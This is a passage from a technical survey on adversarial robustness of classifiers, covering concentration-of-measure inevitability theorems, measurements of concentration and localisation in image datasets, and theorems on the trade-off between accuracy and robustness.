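Earlier papers had separately proved that successful attacks are unavoidable for uniform data on a sphere, for normally distributed data and, in the work of Diochnos and colleagues, for strings of random bits. All three spaces are normal Lévy families, so the general theorem covers them, though with worse constants than the exact inequalities give. It also covers the unit cube, random permutations, and any input made of independent components if the attacker's budget is the number of components changed. With 10,000 independent features and a 1% error rate, an attacker who may change 304 of them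 can cause an error on 99% of inputs. The same inequality holds when the components are training examples, so it also applies to poisoning.

In the general theorem, a classifier's answer is correct if it matches the altered input's true label. A perfect classifier has no error region to enlarge, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

### Spheres and cubes

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, judged an attack's success by the original input's label, and their results hold even for perfect classifiers. They enlarge the set of all inputs the classifier assigns to other classes, instead of the error region used in the general theorem.

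Suppose the inputs lie on the unit sphere in $n$ dimensions, and take a class $c$ to which the classifier assigns at most half of the sphere. The other answers then cover at least half. By the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, enlarging this part by $\varepsilon$ leaves out at most a fraction $\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}$ of the surface, and only inputs in the left-out part are safe from attack. How many inputs of class $c$ can be there depends on how densely the class is packed. Let $V_c$ be the highest density of class $c$ anywhere, as a multiple of the uniform density. A random input from class $c$ is then either already misclassified or open to a successful attack with probability at least

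$$1-V_c\sqrt{\pi/8}\;e^{-(n-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is a distance along the surface. The straight-line distance is shorter, so the bound holds for that as well.

In dimension 1,001 with a budget of 0.1, the bound is 99.6% for a class that covers the whole sphere evenly ($V_c=1$) and 99.2% for one that fills half of it ($V_c=2$). It drops to zero once $V_c$ reaches about 237. (The formula is slightly loose. With the exact area of an enlarged half sphere, the threshold would be near 1,300.) A class reaches a density of 237 times uniform by spreading evenly over a cap that stretches from a pole to within five degrees of the equator. Nearly all of the sphere's area lies in a thin band around any equator, so a class that avoids most of that band is very dense.

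The half-sphere case also shows that the theorem covers attacks that move inputs across the true boundary between classes. If each of two classes fills one half of the sphere, even a classifier that uses the exact boundary can be made to fail on 99.2% of inputs, because nearly all of them lie within 0.1 of that boundary. An attack on a photograph is troubling because the altered picture still shows the same thing, which suggests that photographs don't fill their space the way the theorem's data do.

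Digital images lie in a cube, with every pixel value between 0 and 1. Let $U_c$ be the highest density of class $c$, where a class that fills the cube evenly has $U_c=1$. For a Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$, and again a class that gets at most half of the cube, the bound is

$$1-U_c\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

The formula does not depend on the dimension. With a budget of 1, it gives 99.3% for an evenly spread class in any number of dimensions, although two random points in the 3,072-dimensional cube are about 23 apart. A companion theorem covers an attacker who may change a few values by any amount. For the same class, changing 128 of the 3,072 values is enough to reach 99%.

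The formula also holds when the budget caps the change to each pixel, but it is then nearly useless. A common cap in experiments is 8/255, or about 0.03, and at that value the bound is below zero even for evenly spread data. A better proof wouldn't raise the bound much, because some classifiers are hard to attack under this cap. If a classifier's errors are exactly the images whose first pixel is below 0.01, they make up 1% of the cube, and the attacker can raise the error only to about 4%. Other classifiers are far more vulnerable. If a classifier compares the sum of all 3,072 pixel values with its median, the attacker can shift the sum by about 96, six times its standard deviation of 16, and so push practically every image across the median. Under a per-pixel cap, the attacker gains power by adding up many small changes, which doesn't work against a classifier that ignores most pixels.

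The normal distribution behaves the same way. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) proved that when a cap applies to each coordinate, the slowest-growing set is a half-space that depends on a single coordinate. Guaranteeing 99% then requires a cap of 4.65 standard deviations on every coordinate, which is not a small change. Having many classes makes the cube theorem somewhat more useful. If 1,000 classes are each spread evenly over a thousandth of the cube, a refined version by Shafahi and colleagues gives a bound of about 23% for at least one of them at a cap of 8/255.

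Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, extended the cube theorem to attackers who want one particular wrong answer. If the classifier gives that answer on a fraction $V_0$ of the cube, an extra distance of $\sqrt{\ln(1/V_0)/\pi}$ is enough. For a class that occupies a thousandth of the cube this is about 1.5, in any dimension. (They also corrected a misprint in the original cube theorem, whose exponent read $-2\pi\varepsilon^2$. The formula above has the corrected exponent.)

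### Dimension or density

Every bound for a sphere or cube depends on the density of the class, and a rise in density can completely cancel the effect of higher dimension. Shafahi and colleagues showed this by enlarging the MNIST digits, replacing each pixel with a $b\times b$ block of identical pixels. They proved that a lower limit on every classifier's attacked error holds for the original digits at a Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$ if and only if it holds for the enlarged digits at budget $b\varepsilon$. The Euclidean norm of each image also grows by a factor of $b$, so the budget relative to the norm stays the same. The dimension grows by a factor of $b^2$, but the density rises by just enough to offset this.

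Their experiments partly support this. Networks with ordinary training became much easier to attack as the digits got bigger. According to the theorem, the data can't cause this, so it must come from training. For networks trained on attacked images, the budget needed to fool them doubled each time the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts for the best possible classifiers. A CIFAR-10 network was far easier to attack than one for $56\times56$ digits, although both problems have ten classes and about 3,100 dimensions. Shafahi and colleagues attribute at least part of the difference to density, because neighbouring pixels are less correlated in photographs than in enlarged digits, so the photographs are more spread out. They couldn't measure the density of either dataset, so this explanation is plausible but rests on a comparison of two curves.

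### What robustness requires of the data

The density argument also works in reverse. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, proved that if a robust classifier exists, the data must sit in a very small part of the space. They assume that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, far enough from its edge that the attacker can't leave it. If some classifier has an attacked error of at most $\delta$ at Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$, then at least one class has a share $1-\delta$ of its probability in a set of volume at most

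$$C\,e^{-n\varepsilon},$$

where $C$ is the volume of the region in which the classifier gives that class as its answer. If $K$ classes are equally common, the same holds for every class, with $K\delta$ in place of $\delta$.

Let $A$ be the region where the classifier assigns this class, and let $S$ be the part of $A$ from which an attacker can't escape. The ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around each point of $S$ lies inside $A$. By the Brunn-Minkowski inequality, $|S|^{1/n} + \varepsilon |B|^{1/n} \le |A|^{1/n}$, where $B$ is the unit ball and $|\cdot|$ denotes volume. Since $A$ lies inside $B$, its volume is at most $|B|$, and therefore $|S| \le (1-\varepsilon)^n |A| < e^{-n\varepsilon} |A|$.

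Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated". The term is unfortunate because data that fill the space evenly have the strongest concentration of measure. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use "localised" instead. Pal and colleagues point out that people recognise photographs reliably despite small changes, which suggests that photographs are localised.

Data can meet the volume condition for localisation while extending almost as far as the space itself. In 3,072 dimensions, for example, a ball of radius 0.99 has less than a ten-trillionth of the volume of a ball of radius 1.

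Localisation is not enough for robustness, since all the classes may occupy the same small set. In the running example, the two classes have normal distributions whose means are 4 apart. Suppose we add 3,071 coordinates that are nearly constant and carry no information about the class. We can shrink the volume the data occupies as much as we like by making these coordinates closer to constant. The attacker can still move inputs along the original line, so the unavoidable error at a budget of 1 is still 15.9%.

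Pal and colleagues' sufficient condition therefore also requires separation between classes. Suppose each class has a set that holds at least $1-\delta$ of its probability, and at most a share $\gamma$ of each class lies within $2\varepsilon$ of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has an attacked error of at most $\delta+\gamma$ at budget $\varepsilon$. When the sets are more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, the classifier can answer "class $k$" everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of class $k$'s set, so no attack on an input in that set can change the answer. If the sets are closer, these regions can overlap, and removing the overlaps adds at most $\gamma$ to the attacked error.

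One example uses the same sphere on which attacks looked inevitable. Class 1 lies within a distance of 0.1 of a fixed point $P$, with every distance up to 0.1 equally likely. Class 2 is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. The density of class 1 has no upper limit near $P$, so the sphere theorem gives no bound, and the classes are easy to separate. In dimension 1,001, suppose the classifier assigns class 1 to every input within 0.6 of $P$. An attacker with a budget of 0.5 can't move any class-1 input out of that region and can move practically no class-2 inputs into it. When the classes were evenly spread, a budget of 0.1 was enough for nearly every attack to succeed.

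Pal and colleagues prove only that a robust classifier exists. Finding one from data may be computationally hard.

### Measuring concentration on images

If images had strong concentration of measure, any classifier with a few percent error would be easy to attack. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether images have this property in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*. They looked for the error region most favourable to the classifier, which contains a given share of the images and takes in as few others as possible when enlarged by the attacker's budget. Searching all possible sets is infeasible, so for per-pixel caps they drew boxes around dense clusters of images and used everything outside the boxes as the error region. For Euclidean budgets they used unions of balls. They proved that the smallest share of images in the enlarged region, among sets of these kinds, approaches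 the minimum over all sets if the number of boxes or balls and the number of images grow together at suitable rates. However, their search algorithm may not find the best set of these kinds.

The table compares these regions with the robust networks they used as benchmarks. Each cell gives the error before and after the attack.

| Images and budget | Trained network | Most favourable region found |
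|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 per pixel | 1.2% → 10.7% | 1.4% → 8.3% |
| MNIST, Euclidean 1.5 | 1.0% → 20% | 1.1% → 2.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 per pixel | 12.7% → 53.0% | 14.2% → 29.2% |

For MNIST with a per-pixel cap, the network's result is close to that of the region found. For CIFAR-10, concentration can account for at most 29.2 of the 53.0 percentage points, and a better search could lower that figure but not raise it. Mahloujifar and colleagues therefore concluded that concentration is not the only cause of the networks' vulnerability.

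Prescott and colleagues soon improved the search by using half-spaces, because these grow most slowly under the normal distribution and their distance from any image has a simple formula. For a region with 5% of CIFAR-10 images and a cap of 8/255, the 2019 search had found an attacked error of about 18%, while the half-space search found one below 7%. At this cap, concentration by itself therefore adds less than two percentage points to a 5% error. In *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) derived limits for artificial images that a generative model produces for each class. They too found a large gap between these limits and the robustness of the best networks.

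These searches may overstate how well a defender can do, because a region that grows slowly can still be one that no sensible classifier gets wrong, such as a region full of clear pictures of trucks. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) makes this objection and reports that the errors of leading classifiers fall mostly on images whose labels are uncertain. Its method searches only among regions where labels are uncertain. Searching fewer regions can only raise the minimum, so the limit for realistic classifiers is higher than the half-space figure. Nobody has built a classifier that reaches either limit.

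### Localisation in natural images

Benchmarks such as CIFAR-10 contain only tiny images, and comparing them with larger images from other datasets changes the content as well as the dimension. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues avoided this problem by shrinking large images to several sizes. They used photographs of vegetable seeds (15 classes), photographs of food (30 classes), and synthetic images that a classifier had to match to one of ten image generators.

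To measure localisation, they put a box around all the images of a class, with its sides along the directions in which the images vary most and least. They wrote its volume as $e^{-\lambda n}$, so a larger $\lambda$ means stronger localisation. The table gives the average $\lambda$ over the classes of each dataset.

| Dataset | 32×32 pixels | 64×64 pixels | 96×96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.80 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
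| Food | 0.82 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Image generators | 1.28 | 2.02 | 2.70 |

For the seeds, the geometric mean of the box's side lengths falls from 0.45 to 0.05, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The box's volume therefore shrinks at least exponentially with the dimension, and apparently faster.

The growth of $\lambda$ is probably exaggerated. A $96\times96$ colour image has 27,648 numbers, and a box has zero volume unless there are more images than dimensions. The original datasets had at most a few thousand images per class, so the researchers made at least 30,000 by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering them. This gives about ten images per dimension at the smallest size but barely more than one at the largest, and with so few images the box comes out too thin. If the images were independent and normally distributed, this shortage alone would raise $\lambda$ by almost 0.4 between the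 two sizes, compared with a total rise of 2.1 for the seeds. Using near-copies of the same few hundred photographs could exaggerate the growth further. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say that the extra images are a numerical device and not a faithful sample of the class.

But the cube theorem is uninformative even at the smallest values of $\lambda$. With $\lambda=0.8$, it yields a positive bound only if the attacker changes pixels by about half of the brightness range. In the study, changes of less than 3% of the range made even the most robust networks misclassify 90% of the images they had classified correctly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, similarly concludes that the sphere theorem alone probably doesn't explain successful attacks on real images.

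This removes a proof that robust classification of natural images is impossible, but it doesn't show that it is possible, because a box around one class doesn't determine how far that class is from the others. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider separation generally intractable to check for real image distributions. Calculations of the matching bound showed that training images of different classes are far apart, but with so many dimensions, this is only weak evidence about the distributions they came from.

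The researchers then attacked trained networks at four image sizes from $64\times64$ to $400\times400$. They combined four architectures with four training or defence methods, making 192 networks across the four sizes and three datasets. For each network, they found the mean squared change per pixel at which 90% of attacks on correctly classified images succeed. The table gives this value for the most robust network at the smallest and largest sizes, and the Euclidean distance it implies.

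| Dataset | Squared change, 64×64 | Squared change, 400×400 | Distance, 64×64 | Distance, 400×400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 0.00067 | 0.000043 | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 0.00032 | 0.000057 | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| Image generators | 0.000071 | 0.0000031 | 0.9 | 1.2 |

The squared change falls by a factor of about 6 for food and more than 20 for image generators, so attacks on larger images are harder to see. The total distance rises, but much less than image size does. For the best possible classifier, the distance grew by factors of 1.3 to 2.7. It would have grown by a factor of 6.25 if the larger images were enlarged copies of the small ones, as in the MNIST thought experiment.

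Forcing a particular wrong answer took, on average over the target classes, two to four times the squared change of an ordinary attack. The extra squared change was smaller for larger images, in line with the theorem on such attacks, although its assumptions don't hold for these data.

So attacks do get easier with dimension in practice, and the inevitability theorems can't be the reason. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues don't settle how much of this is due to geometry, the structure of the data or the networks. One of their architectures rescales every image to $224\times224$ before the network processes it, so the network's input stays the same size. But without any defence, the squared change needed to fool it on the seeds data still fell tenfold between the smallest and largest images. At least for this architecture, part of the effect seems to come from the finer control an attacker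 has over a larger image. The drop was steepest for the image generators, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suspect this is because telling generators apart depends on weak cues.

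## Does higher accuracy make a classifier easier to attack?

Neural networks trained to resist attacks are usually less accurate on unaltered data than networks trained normally. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues proved that such a trade-off exists in a fairly simple setting. A year later, Al Makdah and colleagues proved that, under two assumptions, the most accurate classifier is never the least sensitive to an attacker who shifts the statistics of the data. Both results compare classifiers for the same data, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful in itself. Designers often have to give up only a little accuracy to gain robustness.

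### A theorem about shifted statistics

As before, each observation is a single number, and the attacker changes the parameters of the class densities $f_0$ and $f_1$ while the classifier keeps its boundaries, the points where its answer switches. The accuracy $A(y;\theta)$ depends on the boundaries $y=(y_1,\dots,y_n)$ and the list $\theta$ of all the density parameters.

Sensitivity is the rate at which accuracy changes with the parameters. Al Makdah and colleagues use the parameter that has the largest effect:

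$$S(y;\theta)=\max_k\left|\frac{\partial A(y;\theta)}{\partial\theta_k}\right|.$$

If the sensitivity is 0.03, for example, a change of 0.1 in the most influential parameter changes the accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points.

Let $y^*$ be the boundaries of the most accurate classifier. Apart from smooth densities, the theorem has two main assumptions:

- At $y^*$, one parameter $\theta_j$ has a strictly larger effect on accuracy than any other.
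- For at least one boundary $y_i^*$, the best position moves when $\theta_j$ changes, and the curves $p_0f_0$ and $p_1f_1$ have different slopes where they cross at that boundary.

Therefore $\partial S/\partial y\neq 0$ at $y^*$, so some small shift of the boundaries makes the classifier less sensitive, and no shift can make it more accurate.

The proof starts from the fact that accuracy is at its maximum at $y^*$, so $\partial A/\partial y_i=0$ there for every boundary. This remains true when the parameters change, as long as $y^*$ moves along with them. Differentiating the condition with respect to $\theta_j$ gives

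$$\frac{\partial^2A}{\partial y_i\,\partial\theta_j}+\frac{\partial^2A}{\partial y_i^2}\,\frac{\partial y_i^*}{\partial\theta_j}=0.$$

By the first assumption, $S$ equals $|\partial A/\partial\theta_j|$ near $y^*$, so the first term is $\partial S/\partial y_i$ up to sign. In the second term, $\partial^2A/\partial y_i^2$ is, up to sign, the difference between the slopes of $p_0f_0$ and $p_1f_1$. By the second assumption, the second term is nonzero for some boundary, so $\partial S/\partial y_i$ is also nonzero for that boundary.

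The proof also implies that a classifier can gain some robustness with little loss of accuracy. Accuracy is flat at its maximum but sensitivity is not, so a small shift $\delta$ can lower sensitivity in proportion to $\delta$ while lowering accuracy only in proportion to $\delta^2$. If the attacker can change only the mean of class 0 in the running example (means 0 and 4, variance 1), moving the boundary from 2 to 2.2 cuts the sensitivity by a third, from 0.027 to 0.018, and lowers accuracy by 0.2 percentage points. If the attacker then raises that mean by 1, the error is about 7.5%, compared with 9.1% at the original boundary.

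### Two classifiers under attack

Al Makdah and colleagues illustrate the theorem with two equally common classes that follow normal distributions. Class 0 has mean 0 and standard deviation 9, and class 1 has mean 9 and standard deviation 4. The most accurate classifier assigns values between 3.65 and 18.78 to class 1. Its sensitivity is 0.0334, and the most influential parameter is the standard deviation of class 1. A second classifier assigns a wider interval, from 1.83 to 20.60, to class 1 and has a lower sensitivity of 0.0201.

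They then simulated two attacks. The first raises the standard deviation of class 1 from 4 to 7. The second changes the mean and standard deviation of both classes, to 1 and 11 for class 0 and to 7 and 5.5 for class 1. The last row of the table shows another attack, which they didn't try but follows from the formula for accuracy.

| Data | Accuracy of the most accurate classifier | Accuracy of the less sensitive classifier |
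|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 78.9% | 77.7% |
| Wider class 1 | 68.6% | 69.5% |
| All four parameters changed | 68.1% | 69.4% |
| Mean of class 0 raised to 3 | 73.5% | 71.8% |

The less sensitive classifier scores 1.2 points lower on unaltered data and about 1 point higher under each of the two simulated attacks. It scores lower under the attack in the last row because its wider interval includes more of class 0 when that class moves up. Sensitivity is a worst case over the parameters, so a less sensitive classifier can still lose more accuracy from a change in one particular parameter. At the boundaries 1.83 and 20.60, the mean of class 0 already has as much effect as the standard deviation of class 1, so widening the interval much further would raise the sensitivity again.

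A classifier with a single boundary at 3.65 is simpler than either of these. Its accuracy is 78.3% and its sensitivity is 0.027, both lower than the most accurate classifier's. Al Makdah and colleagues take this to explain why linear models sometimes resist attacks better than neural networks, but one example with one-dimensional data is weak evidence for that.

The theorem is narrower than its authors' summary of it. It covers only small shifts of the boundaries near the point of maximum accuracy, so it doesn't show how much accuracy a classifier must lose to become much more robust. To find out, Al Makdah and colleagues searched numerically for the least sensitive classifier at each level of accuracy. In the published version, they report that allowing more than four boundaries, up to nine, brought no improvement at accuracies above 72%. At lower accuracies, the solver had trouble finding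 the true minimum. They conjecture that no number of boundaries can do better than a certain curve, which depends only on the data, but they haven't proved it.

Al Makdah and colleagues also ran an experiment with handwritten digits, but its attacker alters each image separately instead of shifting a whole distribution, as the theorem assumes. Of four networks, those with stronger regularisation were more accurate under attack and less accurate on clean images. This fits the general idea of a trade-off, but it doesn't test the theorem. (A similar trade-off holds for state estimators, which work out the condition of a plant from its sensor readings.)

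### When the most accurate classifier is also the least sensitive

The assumption that one parameter has the largest effect on accuracy is easy to violate. If an attacker slightly raises the mean of class 0, probability mass from that class crosses a boundary at $y$ at the rate $p_0f_0(y)$. The corresponding rate for class 1 is $p_1f_1(y)$. The best boundaries are the points where the two rates are equal. The means of two normal distributions therefore always have equal effects on accuracy at $y^*$, so the assumption can hold only if a standard deviation has a larger effect than either mean.

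Higher accuracy makes the classifier easier to attack in the example with standard deviations 9 and 4. Al Makdah and colleagues also give an example where it doesn't, with means 0 and 5 and standard deviations 4 and 3. In that example, the two means tie for the largest effect, at 0.043, and there is no trade-off at maximum accuracy.

The simplest case has two equally common normal classes with the same standard deviation $\sigma$, and an attacker who can change only the means. The best boundary is halfway between the means. The accuracy there is $1-Q\big(|\mu_1-\mu_0|/2\sigma\big)$, where $Q(t)$ is again the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $t$. Differentiating with respect to either mean gives

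$$S=\frac{1}{2\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\;e^{-(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2/(8\sigma^2)}.$$

(The preprint by Al Makdah and colleagues has $-(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2/2$ in the exponent, which would make the sensitivity in the running example about 400 times too small. The published version leaves this lemma out.)

Moving the boundary from the midpoint towards class 1 reduces the effect of the class-0 mean and increases the effect of the class-1 mean. Since sensitivity is the larger of the two effects, it rises whichever way the boundary moves. In the running example, it is 0.027 at the midpoint and 0.121 at $x=3$. A single boundary is less sensitive than the midpoint only if it lies above 6 or below $-2$, where accuracy is at most about 51%. So the midpoint is the most accurate position and is also less sensitive than nearby positions. Al Makdah and colleagues also consider defining sensitivity as the square root of the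 sum of squared effects, but there is no trade-off in this example under that definition either.

Low sensitivity isn't always worth having. Suppose a classifier for the running example has boundaries at $-2$, 2 and 6, answers "class 0" from $-2$ to 2 and above 6, and answers "class 1" elsewhere. Its accuracy is 95.4%, compared with 97.7% for the classifier with a single boundary at 2, and its sensitivity to the means is practically zero. But if the attacker raises the mean of class 0 by 1, it gets 16.0% of class 0 wrong, and the single-boundary classifier gets 15.9% wrong. Its sensitivity is practically zero only because the mass that leaves the interval on one side is balanced by mass that enters on the other. As long as the mean of class 0 stays below 2 and the mean of class 1 stays above 2, the single boundary is always more accurate.

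The formula for $S$ also gives the effect of improving the data themselves, for instance by installing a less noisy sensor. The table assumes $\sigma=1$ and a boundary at the midpoint.

| Distance between the means | Accuracy | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84.1% | 0.121 |
| 4 | 97.7% | 0.027 |
| 6 | 99.9% | 0.002 |

The error is the area of the tail beyond the boundary, and the sensitivity is half the height of the density at the boundary. Both shrink as the boundary gets farther from the means. Al Makdah and colleagues proved the same pattern for exponential distributions and found it numerically for normal distributions with unequal standard deviations. Higher accuracy therefore comes with lower sensitivity when the classes are better separated, but fine-tuning the boundaries for the same data can increase both accuracy and sensitivity.

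### Attackers who alter single inputs

*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) considers an attacker who picks the worst change to each input, and splits the classifier's error under attack into two parts. These are the ordinary error on unaltered data and the boundary error, which is the probability that the classifier is right about an input but the attacker can push that input across the decision boundary. A more accurate classifier has a smaller ordinary error, so it is easier to attack only if its boundary error is larger by more than the difference in ordinary error.

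This can happen when many weak features together carry a lot of information, as in the earlier example with one strong feature and a hundred weak ones. The conflict is sharper when the strong feature carries less information. Suppose two equally common classes have means $\mu$ and $-\mu$, where $\mu$ has one entry of 1.5 and 100 entries of 0.2. The 101 features are independent with variance 1, and the attacker may change each by up to 0.2.

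The most accurate classifier adds up the features with weights equal to the entries of $\mu$ and checks the sign of the sum. The length of $\mu$ is $\sqrt{1.5^2+100\times0.2^2}=2.5$, so the classifier's error is $Q(2.5)$, or 0.6%. The attack reduces the means of the weak features to zero and the mean of the strong one to 1.3. The weighted sum then has a mean of $1.5\times1.3=1.95$, but its standard deviation is still 2.5 because the weak features add noise even though they no longer carry information. The error under attack is $Q(0.78)$, or 21.8%.

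The most robust classifier uses only the strong feature. Its error is $Q(1.5)$, or 6.7%, on unaltered data and $Q(1.3)$, or 9.7%, under attack. Bhagoji and colleagues proved a formula for normal distributions which shows that no classifier of any kind has a lower error under attack. So no classifier in this example can have both 0.6% error on unaltered data and 9.7% error under attack.

The conflict is this severe only because the attacker's budget is as large as the weak features. The table shows results for smaller budgets. The most accurate classifier has an error of 0.6% on unaltered data at every budget.

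| Budget per feature | Most accurate classifier, attacked | Most robust classifier, attacked | Most robust classifier, unaltered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.9% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| 0.10 | 5.1% | 4.3% | 0.9% |
| 0.15 | 11.3% | 7.5% | 1.8% |
| 0.20 | 21.8% | 9.7% | 6.7% |

Even at a budget of 0.2, a designer can choose a classifier between the most accurate and the most robust. For example, a classifier that gives the strong feature a weight of 1 and each weak feature a weight of 0.02 has an error of 3.1% on unaltered data and 10.1% under attack. Its ordinary error is less than half that of the most robust classifier, while its attacked error is only 0.4 percentage points higher. The attacked error is flat near its minimum, so a small step away from the most robust classifier raises that error only slightly.

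### How much accuracy robustness costs

Mousavi Hosseini, Abouei and Rohban (2021), in *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification*, worked out the trade-off between accuracy and robustness for normally distributed classes in general. They showed that when the classes are equally common, the features are independent, and the attacker can change each feature by at most $\varepsilon$, one classifier is both the most accurate and the most robust exactly when all nonzero entries of $\mu$ have the same size and that size is at least $\varepsilon$. They consider this much symmetry unrealistic, so there is normally some trade-off.

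Its size, however, is only of order $\varepsilon^2$ for small budgets. Suppose the features are independent with variance 1 and all $d$ entries of $\mu$ are nonzero. Let $m$ be the length of $\mu$. The extra error of the most robust classifier on unaltered data is then at most

$$Q\!\left(m-\frac{2C\varepsilon^2}{m}\right)-Q(m),\qquad C=d-\frac{\big(\sum_i|\mu_i|\big)^2}{\sum_i\mu_i^2}.$$

$C$ measures how unequal the features' sizes are and is zero when they are all equal. In the example with 101 features, it is about 27. At a budget of 0.1, the formula limits the loss in accuracy to 0.5 percentage points, and the actual loss is 0.24 points.

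The bound holds only if the budget $\varepsilon$ is at most the smaller of $m^2/(2\sum_i|\mu_i|)$ and $m/(2\sqrt C)$, which is 0.145 in the example. At a budget of 0.2, the formula would give 4.5 points, but the true drop is 6.1. Adding more weak features lowers the limit further, so with many of them the $\varepsilon^2$ law is reassuring only for very small budgets.

Making a classifier robust can reduce its accuracy on unaltered data more when the classes are unequal in size. In the running example, suppose the attacker's budget is 1.5 and class 1 makes up 70% of the data instead of half. The lowest possible error on unaltered data falls from 2.3% to 2.1%, because the classifier can favor the more common class. The error of the most robust classifier on unaltered data rises from 2.3% to 3.9%. Under attack, the two classes look as if their means were only 1 apart, so this classifier relies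 heavily on which class is more common and moves its boundary far into the rarer one. Mousavi Hosseini and colleagues give the exact condition for this effect. It is a problem for attack detectors, since attacks are usually much rarer than normal operation.

When training on attacked inputs lowers a classifier's accuracy because of how the classes are distributed, more data doesn't remove the loss. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) studies a simplified transformer, a type of neural network, that learns to classify from examples in its input. With unlimited data, training on attacked inputs still lowers the model's accuracy by a fixed amount in some settings with normally distributed classes, but not in others.

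The loss of accuracy nearly vanishes under a weaker definition of robustness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lets the classifier fail on a small share of the changes within the budget. For normally distributed classes in $d$ dimensions, the gap between the error under this definition and the lowest ordinary error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ for any permitted share above zero, but doesn't vanish if the share is zero.

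For instance, suppose we add 999 uninformative features to the running example and set a Euclidean budget of 1. A random change of that length moves an input along the one informative direction by only about 0.03. If the classifier may fail on 5% of changes, its error is about 2.6%, compared with 15.9% against the worst change. This guarantee is useful against random disturbances, but a deliberate attacker will look for the rare changes it leaves out.

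### How far the decision boundary moves

All these examples use normal distributions, for which the best classifiers are linear. In October 2026, Morris, Murray and Stinson, in *On the Tradeoff between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved a bound for much more general distributions and for classifiers of any shape. Let $A_0$ be the region where the most accurate classifier answers "class 1", and $A_\varepsilon$ the corresponding region for the most robust classifier at budget $\varepsilon$. Inside any bounded part of the space, the distance between the two regions is at most

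$$C_1\varepsilon\ \text{ if the boundary of } A_0 \text{ is smooth},\qquad C_0\sqrt\varepsilon\ \text{ if it may have corners}.$$

The constants depend on the two distributions but not on $\varepsilon$. An earlier bound by Morris and Murray was of order $\varepsilon^{1/(d+2)}$, which hardly shrinks as $\varepsilon$ decreases when the dimension $d$ is high.

Morris and colleagues call this distance "geometric accuracy", which differs from the accuracy used elsewhere in this field. It is the Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point of one region lies from the other. The theorem therefore limits how far the decision boundary moves, but doesn't directly limit the number of extra errors.

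If the boundary is smooth, the classifiers disagree only in a strip whose width is of order $\varepsilon$. The two classes are almost equally likely near the boundary of $A_0$, so each disagreement adds an error probability that is also of order $\varepsilon$. By this rough calculation, the total added error is of order $\varepsilon^2$, as in the result for normal distributions.

Corners are worse because they lengthen the boundary, and for a small attack budget $\varepsilon$, the damage is roughly proportional to $\varepsilon$ times the boundary's length. In two dimensions, rounding off a corner at scale $r$ shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to $r$, which reduces the damage by about $\varepsilon r$. The rounding also misclassifies an area of order $r^2$, where the densities differ by an amount of order $r$, so it raises the error without an attack by about $r^3$. The two effects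 balance when $r$ is about $\sqrt\varepsilon$.

The theorem assumes the densities are continuous and don't change too abruptly near the boundary. It also requires the difference between them to grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. Without this condition, the attacker might make the classifier change its prediction across a large region where one class is only slightly more likely than the other.

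Morris and colleagues contrast their result with earlier theorems, including that of Tsipras and colleagues, in which robustness and accuracy conflict for all linear classifiers. They argue that flexible classifiers can avoid the conflict. Flexibility doesn't help in the example with 101 features, where linear classifiers are already the best of all classifiers and robustness lowers accuracy by 6.1 points.

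The two results are compatible because the constant can be large. For example, an input whose strong feature is $-8$ and whose weak features are all 0.6 lies on the boundary of the most accurate classifier. To move it into the "class 1" region of the most robust classifier, the attacker would have to change the strong feature by 8, which is 40 times the budget of 0.2. The input is about as long as a typical one, but a strong feature of $-8$ practically never occurs. The Hausdorff distance counts such inputs however rare they are, so a large distance needn't mean many errors.

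The constant for smooth boundaries typically grows in proportion to the dimension. A version of the theorem for finite data needs more examples than anyone could collect in high dimensions. For a smooth boundary, it needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-2d}$ examples, which is about $10^{20}$ in 10 dimensions with a budget of $\varepsilon = 0.1$. A learner may do well with fewer, but the proof doesn't show this.

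### Many small regions

A different kind of conflict appears when the more likely class switches back and forth over short distances. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Peng and Yang, 2026) compares two responses to such a switch. The classifier can ignore it and give one answer throughout, which adds ordinary errors, or follow it, which creates a new boundary where the attacker can succeed.

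Suppose the switch takes place over an interval of width $h$, and the probability of the more likely class rises above one half in proportion to the distance from the boundary. Ignoring the switch then adds about $h^2$ to the error rate under attack, and following it adds about $\varepsilon$. If the attacker's budget $\varepsilon$ is 0.01, a robust classifier should follow switches wider than about 0.1, up to constant factors, and ignore the rest, while the most accurate classifier follows them all.

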